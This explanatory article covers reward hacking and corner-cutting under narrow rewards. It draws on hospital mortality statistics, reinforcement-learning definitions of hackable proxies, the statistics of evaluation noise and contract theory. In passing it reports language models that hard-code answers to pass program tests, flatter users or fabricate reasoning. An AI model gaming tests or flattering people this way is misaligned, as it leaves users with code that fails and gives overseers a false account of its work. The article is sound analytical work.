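# Reward hacking and corner-cutting when rewards rest on few episodes, short horizons or single cases

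## What it means to base a reward on few episodes, short periods or single cases

Reward hacking means raising a measured reward in a way that fails or harms the purpose behind it. Corner-cutting, which is narrower, means saving effort on whatever the measurement does not show while the score stays the same or rises. Both can happen wherever someone pays, ranks or trains by a number, so the literature runs from sales bonuses and hospital ratings to the training of AI systems. In many of these settings the number comes from very little data, such as one quarter's sales, a few dozen operations or a single test. The person who sets the reward usually cares about performance over many more cases and a much longer time. This gap sometimes distorts behaviour, sometimes only misleads whoever reads the score, and sometimes does no harm.

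*The Zero Mortality Paradox in Surgery* (Dimick and Welch, 2008) used records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people, to identify hospitals where no patient had died after a given operation between 1997 and 1999. It covered five operations with death rates above 4% and compared these hospitals with others in 2000. For four of the operations, death rates that year did not differ reliably between the two groups. After colon cancer resection, for example, 6.0% of patients died at the hospitals with no earlier deaths and 6.6% died elsewhere. For abdominal aortic aneurysm repair, the rates were 6.3% and 5.8%. The hospitals with no earlier deaths did worse on pancreatic cancer resection, where 11.2% of their patients died, against 8.7% elsewhere.

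The most likely explanation is that the hospitals with no deaths had operated on few people. MDedge's *Hospitals With Zero Mortality For a Procedure Had Fewer Cases* reports that they had done fewer of all five operations, and Respectful Insolence's *Surgery* (2008), a surgeon's blog post on the study, reports that they did a quarter as many colon resections as other hospitals. A hospital with a true death rate of 6% that performs ten such operations in three years has a 54% chance of having no deaths. With a hundred operations, the chance is 0.2%. Anyone who picks hospitals because they had no deaths will therefore pick small hospitals more than good ones. Such a record may be worth something for some operations, but much less than a patient would guess. For coronary bypass, the death rates in 2000 were 4.0% at the hospitals with no earlier deaths and 5.0% at the others, a difference in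 the expected direction that chance could still explain.

### Episodes, returns and horizons

An episode is one complete run of a task for which someone records a reward. It could be an operation with its follow-up, a game, or an attempt to repair a program. The scoring sample is the set of episodes, cases or tests used to calculate the reward.

The more exact vocabulary belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from trial and reward. An episode there unfolds in steps. At each step t the agent, meaning whoever or whatever acts, is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward r_t. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing; it gives the probability of each action in each state. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the standard definition of the return of an episode as a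 discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The value of a policy is its expected return, J(π) = E[G], the average return over an unlimited number of episodes.

The horizon is the length of time or number of steps whose consequences count towards the reward. It can have a fixed end, as when a bonus depends on one quarter's sales, or later consequences can count for gradually less. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a penalty fifty steps ahead counts towards the return at about 0.5% of its full size, compared with about 60% when γ = 0.99. By a common rule of thumb, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

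A proxy reward is a measured quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give the school exam as an example. Students who know a subject better normally do better in its exams, but a student under enough pressure can raise their result by cheating, without learning anything.

### When a proxy is hackable

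Skalse and colleagues offered the first formal definition of the phenomenon. Take a true reward with expected return J₁, a proxy with expected return J₂, and a set Π of policies that the agent might follow. The two rewards are hackable if Π contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one available policy to another can increase the proxy return while decreasing the true return. It is unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

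Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, the pair of rewards is unhackable, because the owner never prefers a combination of clean rooms that the proxy ranks lower. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. How much a narrow reward can leave out without becoming hackable therefore depends on the combined value of the omitted parts.

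The unhackable version of the reward can still produce corner-cutting. If cleaning takes effort, a robot that the owner rewards for two rooms will clean only those two and leave the kitchen dirty. The robot gets a perfect score, but the owner gets 2 where 3 was possible. The formal definition does not count this as hacking, and the corner-cutting can continue indefinitely.

Unhackable proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may follow any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. If two rewards rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change in those frequencies raises one expected return and lowers the other, and an agent with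 randomised policies can make nearly any small change. The result holds even among policies that already score well on the proxy. But for any finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, some informative proxy that is not identical to the true reward is unhackable.

So almost every practical reward is hackable in this sense, which makes the label a weak predictor of hacking. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true return. They built small artificial environments, such as grids of at most 14 by 14 squares, drew true rewards and proxies at varying distances from each other, and optimised the proxies with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return first rose and then fell. That figure depends on how they sampled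 environments and rewards, so it should not be applied to hospitals or language models, but it does show that hacking can be much less common than hackability.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, think the definition is too strict to be useful and propose another. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward across the situations that some ordinary "base policy" encounters. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true return lower than the base policy's. In a traffic simulator, for instance, average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives roughly as people do. The correlation gives no information about situations that the base policy seldom or never reaches, and an optimised policy may well reach them. This definition suits narrow rewards better because it takes into account which situations the base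 policy covers. It also sets a much higher bar for calling something a hack. The two-room robot, for example, is not hacking if it replaced a robot that cleaned one room.

Current usage of "reward hacking" is looser than either definition. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists wordiness, flattery of the user and fabricated reasoning among the ways it appears in language models.

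Both formal definitions compare expected returns, but a designer can only observe the average return over n episodes. Suppose the reward is exactly right, so that hacking is impossible, and two policies succeed 50% and 55% of the time. The worse policy will get a strictly higher score about 30% of the time if each is run for 25 episodes, but almost never if each is run for 2,500. This error comes from the small sample rather than a bad proxy, so theorems about proxies don't cover it.

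### Three ways for a reward to be narrow

A score based on a few randomly drawn cases is noisy. It is usually wrong, even though it is correct on average, and the error shrinks towards zero as more cases are added.

A short period, unlike a small number of episodes, causes an error that more episodes don't correct. Dimick and Welch counted deaths in hospital or within 30 days of the operation, so a patient who went home and died on day 31 was recorded as a survivor, however many patients were included. Similarly, suppose a machine operator skips maintenance, which saves 1 unit within the bonus period but loses 3 units afterward. Averaging over more such periods makes the estimate more precise, but skipping still looks like a gain of 1 unit when it is a loss of 2.

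With a single known case there is no coverage at all. The agent, or whoever builds it, can fit behaviour to that case and let everything else go. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) mentions language models that write hard-coded answers to pass the tests on a program, where the user wanted code that works in general. Repeating the case is little help. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score into a part that comes from which questions happened to be in the test and a part that comes from luck in answering them. If a model answers each of n questions K times, the variance is

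(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n,

where x is the model's chance of success on a question and σ² the scatter of its answers to that question. Repetition reduces only the second term. In Miller's worked example, with chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 1, unlimited repetition removes two thirds of the variance and leaves the last third untouched. For one question that remainder is still a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. And this assumes that somebody drew the question at random. If the agent knew it beforehand, the score may reveal nothing about the other questions.

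The problem with scoring a single case comes more from the agent knowing which case it is than from there being only one. If an inspector draws one case at random after all the work is done, the expected score is the average over all cases, so an agent that cares about expected reward has the same reason to do each case well as if every case counted. This holds for a linear scheme, where the reward rises by the same amount for each unit of measured performance, but it can fail for a threshold scheme, which gives a reward only above a set level. Twenty fixed tests that the agent can read beforehand are more like one known case than like twenty random ones.

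*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* also repeats a classification by Pan and colleagues (2022), who sort the faults of proxies into misweighting, ontological and scope errors. A scope error means measuring the right thing over too small a domain, for example too short a time. Basing a reward on a short period or a single known case is a scope error. Basing it on a small random sample is none of the three, because the reward is defined correctly.

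### Random error, gaming and neglect

A person or system can also get a misleading score through random error, gaming or neglect. Random error requires no action by anyone: the average hospital with ten patients gets its zero by luck. Gaming is behaviour aimed at the score. One form is case selection, in which the score improves because different cases count and not because anyone handles them better, as when a hospital turns away frail patients. Another is timing gaming, which shifts work, sales or costs across the boundary of a reward period, as when a sales team pulls next quarter's orders into this one. Neglect is the failure to maintain things that earn no reward. A hospital may let its care after the thirtieth day decline because it spent the money on care that is measured, without trying to improve its rating.

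People game a score deliberately, but a learned program need not intend anything. The nearest equivalent in a program is behaviour that training has strengthened because it raises the score in a way the designer did not want.

These causes leave different traces. A score due to luck falls back when the same rule is applied to new cases, which is the pattern Dimick and Welch found. But a hospital that keeps turning away frail patients should keep its low death rate, at least until someone adjusts for how ill the patients were (according to Respectful Insolence, Dimick and Welch did adjust for age, urgency and other diseases, among other things). Exposing gaming requires a measure that the agent did not know about or could not influence. Even that measure can miss neglect, which shows up only when somebody measures the particular thing that was neglected.

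### How large the errors from small samples are

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the average of such a draw and the true average. It equals √(Var(s)/n), where Var(s) is the variance of a single score. For outcomes that are either success or failure, with success rate p, it becomes

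√(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 84% on a test of 164 questions has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for a score of 65.5% on 5,000 questions. About 95% of the time, the model's true accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of its score. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

The same formula explains much about league tables. Tu and Gilthorpe (2007), in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, re-examined the death rates of 152 English hospital trusts after a newspaper had named the best and the worst. As the standard error predicts, the rates of small trusts varied more widely, so small trusts tend to fall at the extremes of a ranking. Small samples also hide bad performers. *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons*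 calculates that a reviewer who accepts a 0.1% risk of a false accusation could call a surgeon with 50 of these operations an outlier only if the surgeon's death rate was more than five times the average.

The n in the formula counts independent cases, which may be far fewer than the recorded ones. Miller's example is a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to miss several of the questions about it. Allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

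The standard error formula is unreliable for small samples. If every case succeeds, p(1 − p) is zero and so is the standard error, even though the true success rate is still uncertain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known success rates and found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. Tests this small or smaller are common, and they cite a mathematics competition with 15 problems and a machine-learning benchmark with 75 tasks. One of the alternatives they recommend starts with every success rate equally likely and updates on the results. After 20 successes in 20 attempts, it puts the true rate between 84% and 99.9%, so a perfect score on 20 cases is compatible with a system that fails one case in seven.

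Rare failures are the awkward part of this. If a failure occurs with probability p in each independent episode, the chance that n episodes show none of it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A failure that occurs in 2% of episodes has about a 67% chance of never appearing in a 20-episode test. To have a 95% chance of showing it at least once, a test needs 149 episodes. An agent that saves effort by ignoring a danger that arises in 2% of episodes will therefore usually get full marks on a short test.

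Whether a given amount of noise matters depends on how much the agents really differ, and reliability expresses this. It is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between those scored. Let their true rates vary with variance B, and let the result of a single case scatter around each agent's own rate with variance W. The reliability of one case is then ρ = B/(B + W). Averaging over n cases leaves B as it is and divides W by n, so the reliability of the average is B/(B + W/n), which rearranges to the Spearman–Brown formula:

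nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Suppose agents' true success rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, a difference most employers would care about. A score based on one case then has a reliability of only 0.01. Averaging 25 cases raises the reliability to 0.20, which means four fifths of the variation in scores is due to chance, and reaching 0.80 takes about 400 cases. In *Are mortality rates for different operations related?*, Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer (2006) judge death rates for single operations, except heart surgery, to be unreliable for this reason. Report cards that grade doctors on their diabetic patients have the same problem.

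Noise in scores does the most harm when someone uses those scores to choose between options. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because a high estimate is partly a sign of good luck. If the options are equally good, the winner's estimate is on average 0.85 standard errors above its true value with three options, and about 1.54 above with ten. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of an agent, each with a true success rate of 50%, and keeps the one that scores best. The winner will score about 65% if each version is tested on 25 episodes, and about 51.5% if each is tested on 2,500, even though none of them has gamed the test. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) also uses the case of equal candidates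 to isolate the bias that comes from selection.

The table gives all four quantities for one setting. The true success rate is 50%, except in the reliability column, where the agents' true rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

| Episodes per agent | Standard error (points) | Chance of missing a 2% failure | Reliability of the score | Average score of the best of ten equal agents |
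|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 60% | 0.20 | 65% |
| 100 | 5 | 13% | 0.50 | 58% |
| 400 | 2.5 | 0.03% | 0.80 | 54% |
| 2,500 | 1 | practically none | 0.96 | 51.5% |

Real candidates are seldom exactly equal, and the overstatement shrinks as the gaps between them widen. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their earlier figure for three options spaced one standard error apart, raising the overstatement from 0.22 to 0.54 standard errors. At that spacing the chooser still picks the best option 73% of the time, so it can be sensible to choose the option with the highest score without taking that score at face value. The gaps in published comparisons of language models are often smaller than one standard error. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such statistics, re-analysed one public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically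 significant.

Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and pulling noisier estimates further. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that its author and his co-authors published much the same hierarchical Bayesian analysis a year later. The simplest version multiplies the estimate's distance from the expected value by its reliability. If an agent scores 65% on 25 episodes and comes from the group whose true rates centre on 50% with a spread of 5 points, the reliability is 0.20 and the best estimate of its true rate is 50 + 0.20 × 15, or 53%. The correction needs a believable figure for the spread, which a designer with ten agents and 25 episodes each can estimate only roughly, and it doesn't account for harm that occurs after the horizon.

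## Contract theory: when pay on a narrow measure distorts effort

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party, the principal, should pay another, the agent, whose effort the principal cannot observe. A simple result in this field shows when a narrow reward does no more harm than a broad one. When the inspector draws one case at random, paying on that case alone gives exactly the same incentives as paying on every case, provided that the draw is unbiased and stays secret until the work is done, pay is linear in the score, and the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares about the average payment but not its spread.

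### Why one random case can be enough

Suppose an agent handles N cases and chooses a plan of effort e, which may treat some cases better than others. Case i gets a score with expected value mᵢ(e), and the plan costs the agent C(e). If the principal pays a salary s plus b times the average score, the agent's expected payoff is

s + b · [m₁(e) + … + m_N(e)]/N − C(e).

Now suppose the principal draws one case after the work, with each case having probability 1/N, and pays s plus b times the score on that case alone. The agent expects b · mᵢ(e) with probability 1/N for each i, which adds up to the same expression. Since the two payoffs agree for every plan, the best plan is the same under both. This holds for any cost C, including one where the cases compete for the agent's time. The same argument works for a random sample of any size.

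For example, an employer could pay a cleaner €1 for each of 100 clean rooms, or inspect one room at random and pay €100 if it is clean. A cleaner who skips a room loses €1 under the first scheme and risks a 1% chance of losing €100 under the second. If a room takes €0.60 worth of effort, a risk-neutral cleaner does all the rooms under either scheme. But to give the same incentive, the payment for the inspected room has to be 100 times the payment per room. If the employer will pay at most €50, cleaning a room adds only €0.50 to the cleaner's expected pay, so the cleaner does none of them.

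If the principal is twice as likely to pick one case as another, the agent has twice the incentive to do the first one well. Dividing each reward by the probability that its case is picked corrects this bias, unless that probability is zero. It was zero for deaths after the thirtieth day, which Dimick and Welch did not count.

### Secret and announced tests

If the agent learns of the draw before starting work, the chosen case has a weight of 1 and all others 0. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, shows that whether secrecy is better depends on how hard the agent finds the work. He compares the problem to police who can watch only part of a road. Drivers who know where the police are will slow down only there. Drivers who don't know will slow down everywhere if the expected fine is large enough, and otherwise not at all.

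Suppose a course has 100 topics, a test covers 10 of them, and students earn a reward of 10 for each tested topic they know. If the tested topics are secret, learning any one topic has an expected reward of 1. A quick student, for whom the effort of learning a topic offsets 0.5 of reward, will learn all 100, while a slow student, for whom it offsets 2, will learn none. Once the teacher announces the tested topics, both students learn exactly those 10, which is 90 fewer for the quick student and 10 more for the slow one. Lazear therefore recommends announcing the exact requirements to students who find learning difficult.

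This doesn't contradict the one-case result, because the incentive here is weak due to the small reward. With a reward of 30 per tested topic, a secret test would lead both students to learn everything. Announced tests make sense where the principal can't raise rewards or penalties enough, which is common, since fines, grades and bonuses all have practical limits.

### Agents who dislike risk

Pay that depends on one case varies more than pay that depends on many, and most people want compensation for that. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out the standard calculation. Output is the agent's action a plus normally distributed noise with variance σ², and pay is s plus b times output. The agent has constant absolute risk aversion r, meaning that the dislike of a given gamble doesn't depend on wealth. The contract is then worth the same to the agent as a certain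 payment of

s + b·a − c(a) − ½ r b² σ²,

where c(a) is the cost of the action. The agent chooses the action at which the marginal cost of effort equals b, and σ² plays no part in that choice. So at a given bonus rate, noise doesn't weaken effort in this model. It makes the contract less attractive, and the principal has to pay a higher salary to get the agent to accept it. The bonus rate that maximises the total surplus of both parties is

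b* = 1 / (1 + r σ² c″),

where c″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises. Averaging over n independent cases replaces σ² with σ²/n. If r σ² c″ = 1 for a single case, the best rate is 0.5 with one case and 0.96 with 25. Paying on few cases then leads to weaker incentives because the principal sensibly turns the rate down.

All this assumes noise that the agent can't control. With a random draw, the risk also includes differences between cases, which the agent does control. Scores of 10 and 2 have the same average as two scores of 6, but a risk-averse agent who expects a draw prefers the even pair. The agent may therefore spread effort more evenly than the principal would like, for instance when one case would benefit much more from extra attention than another.

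In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) explains that randomising pay is normally wasteful because the principal could offer a certain payment that the agent likes just as much and that costs less on average. If the principal already has every score, paying on one drawn at random therefore only adds risk, and the average is a better basis. Holmström notes that when scores are independent and normally distributed with a known variance, the sample mean contains all the information they provide about mean effort. Paying on a single random case makes sense when scoring is expensive.

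Laboratory economists face a similar problem because they ask a participant for many decisions and want each one made as if it were the only one. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018), in *Incentives in Experiments*, prove that paying for one randomly chosen decision is essentially the only scheme that achieves this if the experimenter assumes only statewise monotonicity. Here, that means a participant prefers one set of choices to another if it gives them something they like better whichever decision is drawn. Participants don't have to be risk-neutral. Someone who prefers a safe €10 to a gamble on €25 does best to choose the €10, because the choice matters only if that decision is drawn, and then no other payment is at stake.

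Paying for every decision requires a different assumption, "no complementarities at the top", which means that the participant's favourite options from each decision together make up their favourite bundle. A person who would take one gamble but not ten at once may violate it. Even random payment can fail in practice if people treat the decisions as connected. *Separated Decisions* reports that paying for one random row of a list of choices gives proper incentives when the rows appear in random order on separate screens, but not when they appear together as a list. The theorem also concerns choices that take no effort, so it doesn't settle how an agent will divide a working day among cases.

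### What a threshold does

Linearity is the condition that real pay schemes break most often. Suppose an agent can use a careful method that scores 6 every time, or a gamble that scores 10 or 0 with equal chance, averaging 5. Both take the same effort. Under a linear scheme, a risk-neutral agent chooses the careful method whether the principal scores one case or a thousand. If the principal instead pays a fixed bonus for an average of at least 7, the careful method never wins it, despite its higher average. An agent who gambles on every case has a 50% chance of winning the bonus if the principal scores one case, 31% with four cases and about 0.004% with a hundred.

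With a hundred cases, neither method has a realistic chance of winning the bonus. This nearly removes the reward for gambling, but an agent who can save effort by working badly has no reason not to. The threshold matters at least as much as the sample size. If the principal lowers it to 5.5, then even on a single case the careful method always wins the bonus and the gamble wins at most half the time.

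Case selection, where the agent picks which case counts, has a similar effect under linear pay. An agent who can submit the best of four attempts expects 9.4 from gambling and 6 from careful work, so the worse method is more profitable even though every score is accurate.

### Rare and severe penalties

Thresholds still have a strong theoretical defence. As Gibbons recounts, James Mirrlees showed in 1974 that some contracts with a single step are better than the best linear contract. These contracts pay a normal wage unless output falls below a very low limit, which triggers a penalty. The agent works hard to avoid the penalty but bears little risk, because output almost never falls that low.

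The reason lies in the tails of the normal distribution. Put the limit z standard deviations below the output expected from proper effort, and let the penalty cost the agent L in utility. The agent suffers it with probability Φ(−z), and a little more effort lowers that probability at the rate φ(z)/σ, where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. To support effort with marginal cost c′, the principal needs L · φ(z)/σ = c′. The expected loss to the agent from the penalty is then

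L · Φ(−z) = c′ σ · Φ(−z)/φ(z).

As z grows, the expected loss falls towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/z, because proper effort reduces the probability of worse results by a larger factor. With c′σ = 1, a limit two standard deviations down requires a penalty of about 18.5, which the agent incurs 2.3% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.42. At four standard deviations, the expected loss is only 0.24, but the penalty is almost 7,500 and the agent incurs it about once in 32,000 times.

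Few principals can impose a penalty like that. The scheme also depends on exactly how often very rare outcomes occur, and a scoring sample of a few dozen cases provides almost no information about that. If breakdowns outside the agent's control are slightly more common than the normal distribution implies, the penalty will fall mostly on agents who worked properly.

Holmström finds the same sensitivity in the standard model more generally. The optimal payment for an outcome depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the outcome is under high effort than under low effort. In effect, the principal pays more for stronger evidence of effort. When the noise has two peaks, a higher output can be weaker evidence of effort than a lower one. The optimal contract may then pay less for the higher output, so an agent who could discard some of it unnoticed would do so.

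### Why linear schemes are harder to exploit

Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, replace the single action of the earlier models with a long sequence. In Gibbons's summary, the agent acts once a day, sees each day's result before choosing the next action, and can't affect any other day's result. The agent also has constant absolute risk aversion, which gives money x a utility of −e^(−rx). If the agent has already earned w, the utility of earning another x is

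−e^(−r(w + x)) = e^(−rw) · (−e^(−rx)).

Past earnings only multiply the utility of every future plan by the same positive number, so they can't change which plan is best. Each day poses the same problem, and the best contract for one day is the best contract for every day. If a day's work either succeeds and pays s₁ or fails and pays s₀, then after m days with k successes the agent has earned

m·s₀ + k·(s₁ − s₀).

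The total is linear in the number of successes, regardless of their order. With more than two kinds of outcome, it is linear in accounts that count how often each kind occurred. In Holmström and Milgrom's continuous-time version, the agent controls the average drift of accounts that fluctuate randomly. The solution is the same as if the agent chose the mean of a normal distribution once and the principal could only use linear pay. This partly justifies the formula for b* above, which assumed linear pay.

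Gibbons thinks the model's assumptions are too strong to justify linear contracts in general, and he values the model mainly for drawing attention to gaming. If pay is a non-linear function of the yearly total, the agent's incentive changes from day to day with the total so far. Under a step contract, the agent stops making an effort as soon as the total passes the hurdle.

In the threshold example, suppose the principal scores four cases and pays a bonus for an average of 7, which requires 28 points, and the agent sees each result before starting the next case. The agent gambles on the first case. If it scores 10, careful work on the other three brings the total to exactly 28. If it scores 0, the agent has to gamble on all three and win each time. This strategy earns the bonus 56% of the time, compared with 31% for gambling on all four cases. Most of the gain comes from mixing the two methods,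 since a fixed plan to gamble once and work carefully three times would succeed 50% of the time. The rest comes from seeing the interim results, which the agent can also use to decide when to stop trying. With 30 points after three cases, it can neglect the fourth, and with no points after two, it can no longer earn the bonus.

A linear scheme gives no such opportunity, because each extra point is worth the same whatever the total. Gibbons's evidence that effort depends on past performance includes studies of bonuses tied to quotas. He also describes how division managers at H.J. Heinz, who got bonuses only if earnings had risen since the previous year, produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at some cost to the firm.

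### Two meanings of linear

Hellwig and Schmidt (2001), in *Discrete-Time Approximations of the Holmström-Milgrom Brownian-Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision*, point out that most results of the 1987 model don't show that pay should be a fixed share of profit, although people often cite the model as proof of this. Pay can be linear in the number of times each outcome occurs without being linear in total profit. Suppose the best one-day contract pays 0, 3 or 4 for a profit of 0, 1 or 2. The agent then earns 6 for two days with a profit of 1 each, but only 4 for a day with 0 and a day with 2, although the total profit is the same.

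Hellwig and Schmidt also note that manipulation, which supplies the intuition for linear pay, plays no role in the original day-by-day model, because the principal sees every result. Even a principal who sees only a running total of profits can work out each day's result by subtraction. To get pay that is linear in profit, Hellwig and Schmidt assume that the principal sees only the final total and that the agent can destroy profits unnoticed. A linear scheme is then approximately optimal if the periods are short enough. This result applies most directly to rewards based on a single final total, such as yearly sales. A principal with detailed records may do better by paying according to the pattern of results.

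Diamond's *Managerial Incentives* (working paper 1995, published 1998) gives a different reason for nearly linear pay. The agent decides whether to make an effort and then chooses among strategies with different odds. If only effort mattered, the principal would concentrate pay on the outcomes that best indicate effort, and such a scheme is rarely linear. But pay also affects the choice of strategy, and only pay proportional to the principal's own returns leads the agent to choose the strategy with the highest expected return. When profits are in the billions and a few million is enough to motivate effort, a poor choice of strategy costs far more than an inefficient bonus, so the optimal scheme approaches a linear one. This result holds only if the agent can shift the odds between outcomes in enough different ways. If the agent's choices are more limited, the principal can still use a non-linear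 scheme without distorting them.

Diamond also considers an agent who can take any fair gamble, meaning one that leaves expected output unchanged, and buy any fair insurance. He proves that no scheme then motivates effort more cheaply than proportional pay. Suppose output ranges from 0 to 10, and effort costs the agent 1 and raises expected output from 4 to 6. A half share of output gives the agent just enough reason to work and costs the principal 3 on average. A bonus for reaching 7 also costs 3, since a hard-working agent can gamble to get there with probability 6/7 and a lazy one with probability 4/7. A bonus for reaching 5 costs 5, because a lazy agent can gamble to get there with probability 4/5, so the bonus must be large to make effort worthwhile.

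Later theorists of robust contracts assume that the principal knows only some of the agent's options and wants a guaranteed minimum payoff whatever the others are. Suppose the careful method scores 6 and costs the agent 1, and the principal values each point at 1 and pays half the score. The agent can secure 3 − 1 = 2 by working carefully, so any unknown method the agent prefers must pay at least 2 on average, which requires an average score of at least 4. The principal therefore keeps at least 2 on average, whichever method the agent uses. Under a bonus of 3 for a score of at least 5, careful work is still worth 2 to the agent. But a trick that costs the agent nothing and scores 5 two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise also pays 2 on average, and it leaves the principal only 1.33. A linear scheme protects the principal because it ties the agent's expected pay to the expected score, but it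 does not protect outcomes that the score leaves out.

### Several tasks and one measure

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multi-Task Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an agent with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In their main version, the agent cares how much total attention the tasks take but not how it is divided among them, and so puts each hour wherever it earns more. Any bonus on the measured task, however small, then draws attention away from a task that earns nothing.

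In Holmström and Milgrom's model, fixed wages can therefore be optimal in some jobs even when good measures of output exist and agents respond strongly to incentive pay. The argument also assumes that people will do some work without a bonus. An agent on a fixed wage is then indifferent about how to divide that work, and so is willing to divide it as the principal asks. If both tasks are essential, that division can be worth more than extra effort on one of them. Their standard illustration is teaching to a test. They also mention a case of gaming and not just neglect, in which a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina gave students answers to state tests in 1989 to improve her own rating.

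Gibbons gives a version that is easy to calculate. The agent chooses two actions, a₁ and a₂, at a cost of ½a₁² + ½a₂². The principal cares about y = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ but can pay only on p = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, apart from noise. A risk-neutral agent with bonus rate b chooses a₁ = g₁b and a₂ = g₂b, and the best rate is

b* = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)/(g₁² + g₂²) = (|f|/|g|) cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the vectors f = (f₁, f₂) and g = (g₁, g₂). The closer the measure points to what the principal wants, the stronger the incentive should be. If both actions matter equally but the measure picks up only the first, then b* = 1, the agent does none of the second, and the two parties get half the surplus that was possible. The costs are separate here, so the bonus doesn't pull effort away from the second action. It just fails to encourage it.

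The noise in p doesn't affect the angle, so scoring more cases doesn't increase effort on the neglected action. Greater precision can even do harm if the tasks compete for attention and the principal responds by raising the bonus, as the formula for risk-averse agents recommends. For the same reason, Gibbons warns against choosing a measure because it correlates well with the goal. A division's earnings and its firm's share price may move together because both follow the business cycle, but a bonus on earnings still encourages managers to ignore the long run.

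### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems and conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". They start from five axioms. Output quality has N ≥ 2 dimensions, and an evaluation system captures only K < N of them. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation and is limited. The fifth axiom, which the main result doesn't use, is that each additional tool creates new dimensions of quality, both on its own and in combination with other tools.

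"Finite evaluation" here means too few measured dimensions, not too few samples. An evaluation that measures accuracy but not safety has K < N even if it covers a million episodes. The theorem doesn't apply to an evaluation that measures every dimension on a single episode, however noisy the score, because K = N. A fixed list of test cases that the agent knows beforehand fits the model if each possible case counts as a separate dimension, because the agent knows which cases carry no reward.

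The main proposition compares the agent's division of effort with the one that is best for the principal, whose objective gives each dimension i a weight wᵢ. Wang and Huang assume that the agent behaves as if its own weights were

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for each measured dimension,
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for each unmeasured dimension.

Here rᵢ is the positive reward attached to a dimension, and λ, strictly between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the reward, rather than the principal's own goals, drives behaviour. Effort on each dimension has diminishing returns. The proposition states that the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured dimension than the principal would want, that it puts in strictly less if both plans give every dimension some effort, and that the principal ends up worse off. In the proof, the ratio of the agent's weight to the principal's is 1 − λ for unmeasured dimensions and higher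 for the others. Because the budget is fixed, effort has to move away from the dimensions with the lowest ratio.

The mathematics is sound, but most of the conclusion follows from the assumed weights. If the reward adds weight to every measured dimension and none to the rest, underinvestment in the rest follows almost immediately. This assumption isn't one of the five axioms. The third axiom, that effort responds to the evaluation, is much weaker.

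K < N is also not enough to produce a distortion. Suppose an evaluator draws one of the N dimensions at random after the work and pays N·wᵢ for each unit of quality on it. Each evaluation measures a single dimension, but the expected reward equals the principal's objective, so a risk-neutral agent divides its effort exactly as the principal wants. This is the one-random-case result with dimensions in place of cases. A single overall score that weighted every dimension correctly would also avoid the distortion. Wang and Huang object that such a score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, but in their model that dimension would be the principal's objective. The real obstacle is that some qualities are too hard to measure however much the principal spends, and for those the model's prediction is plausible.

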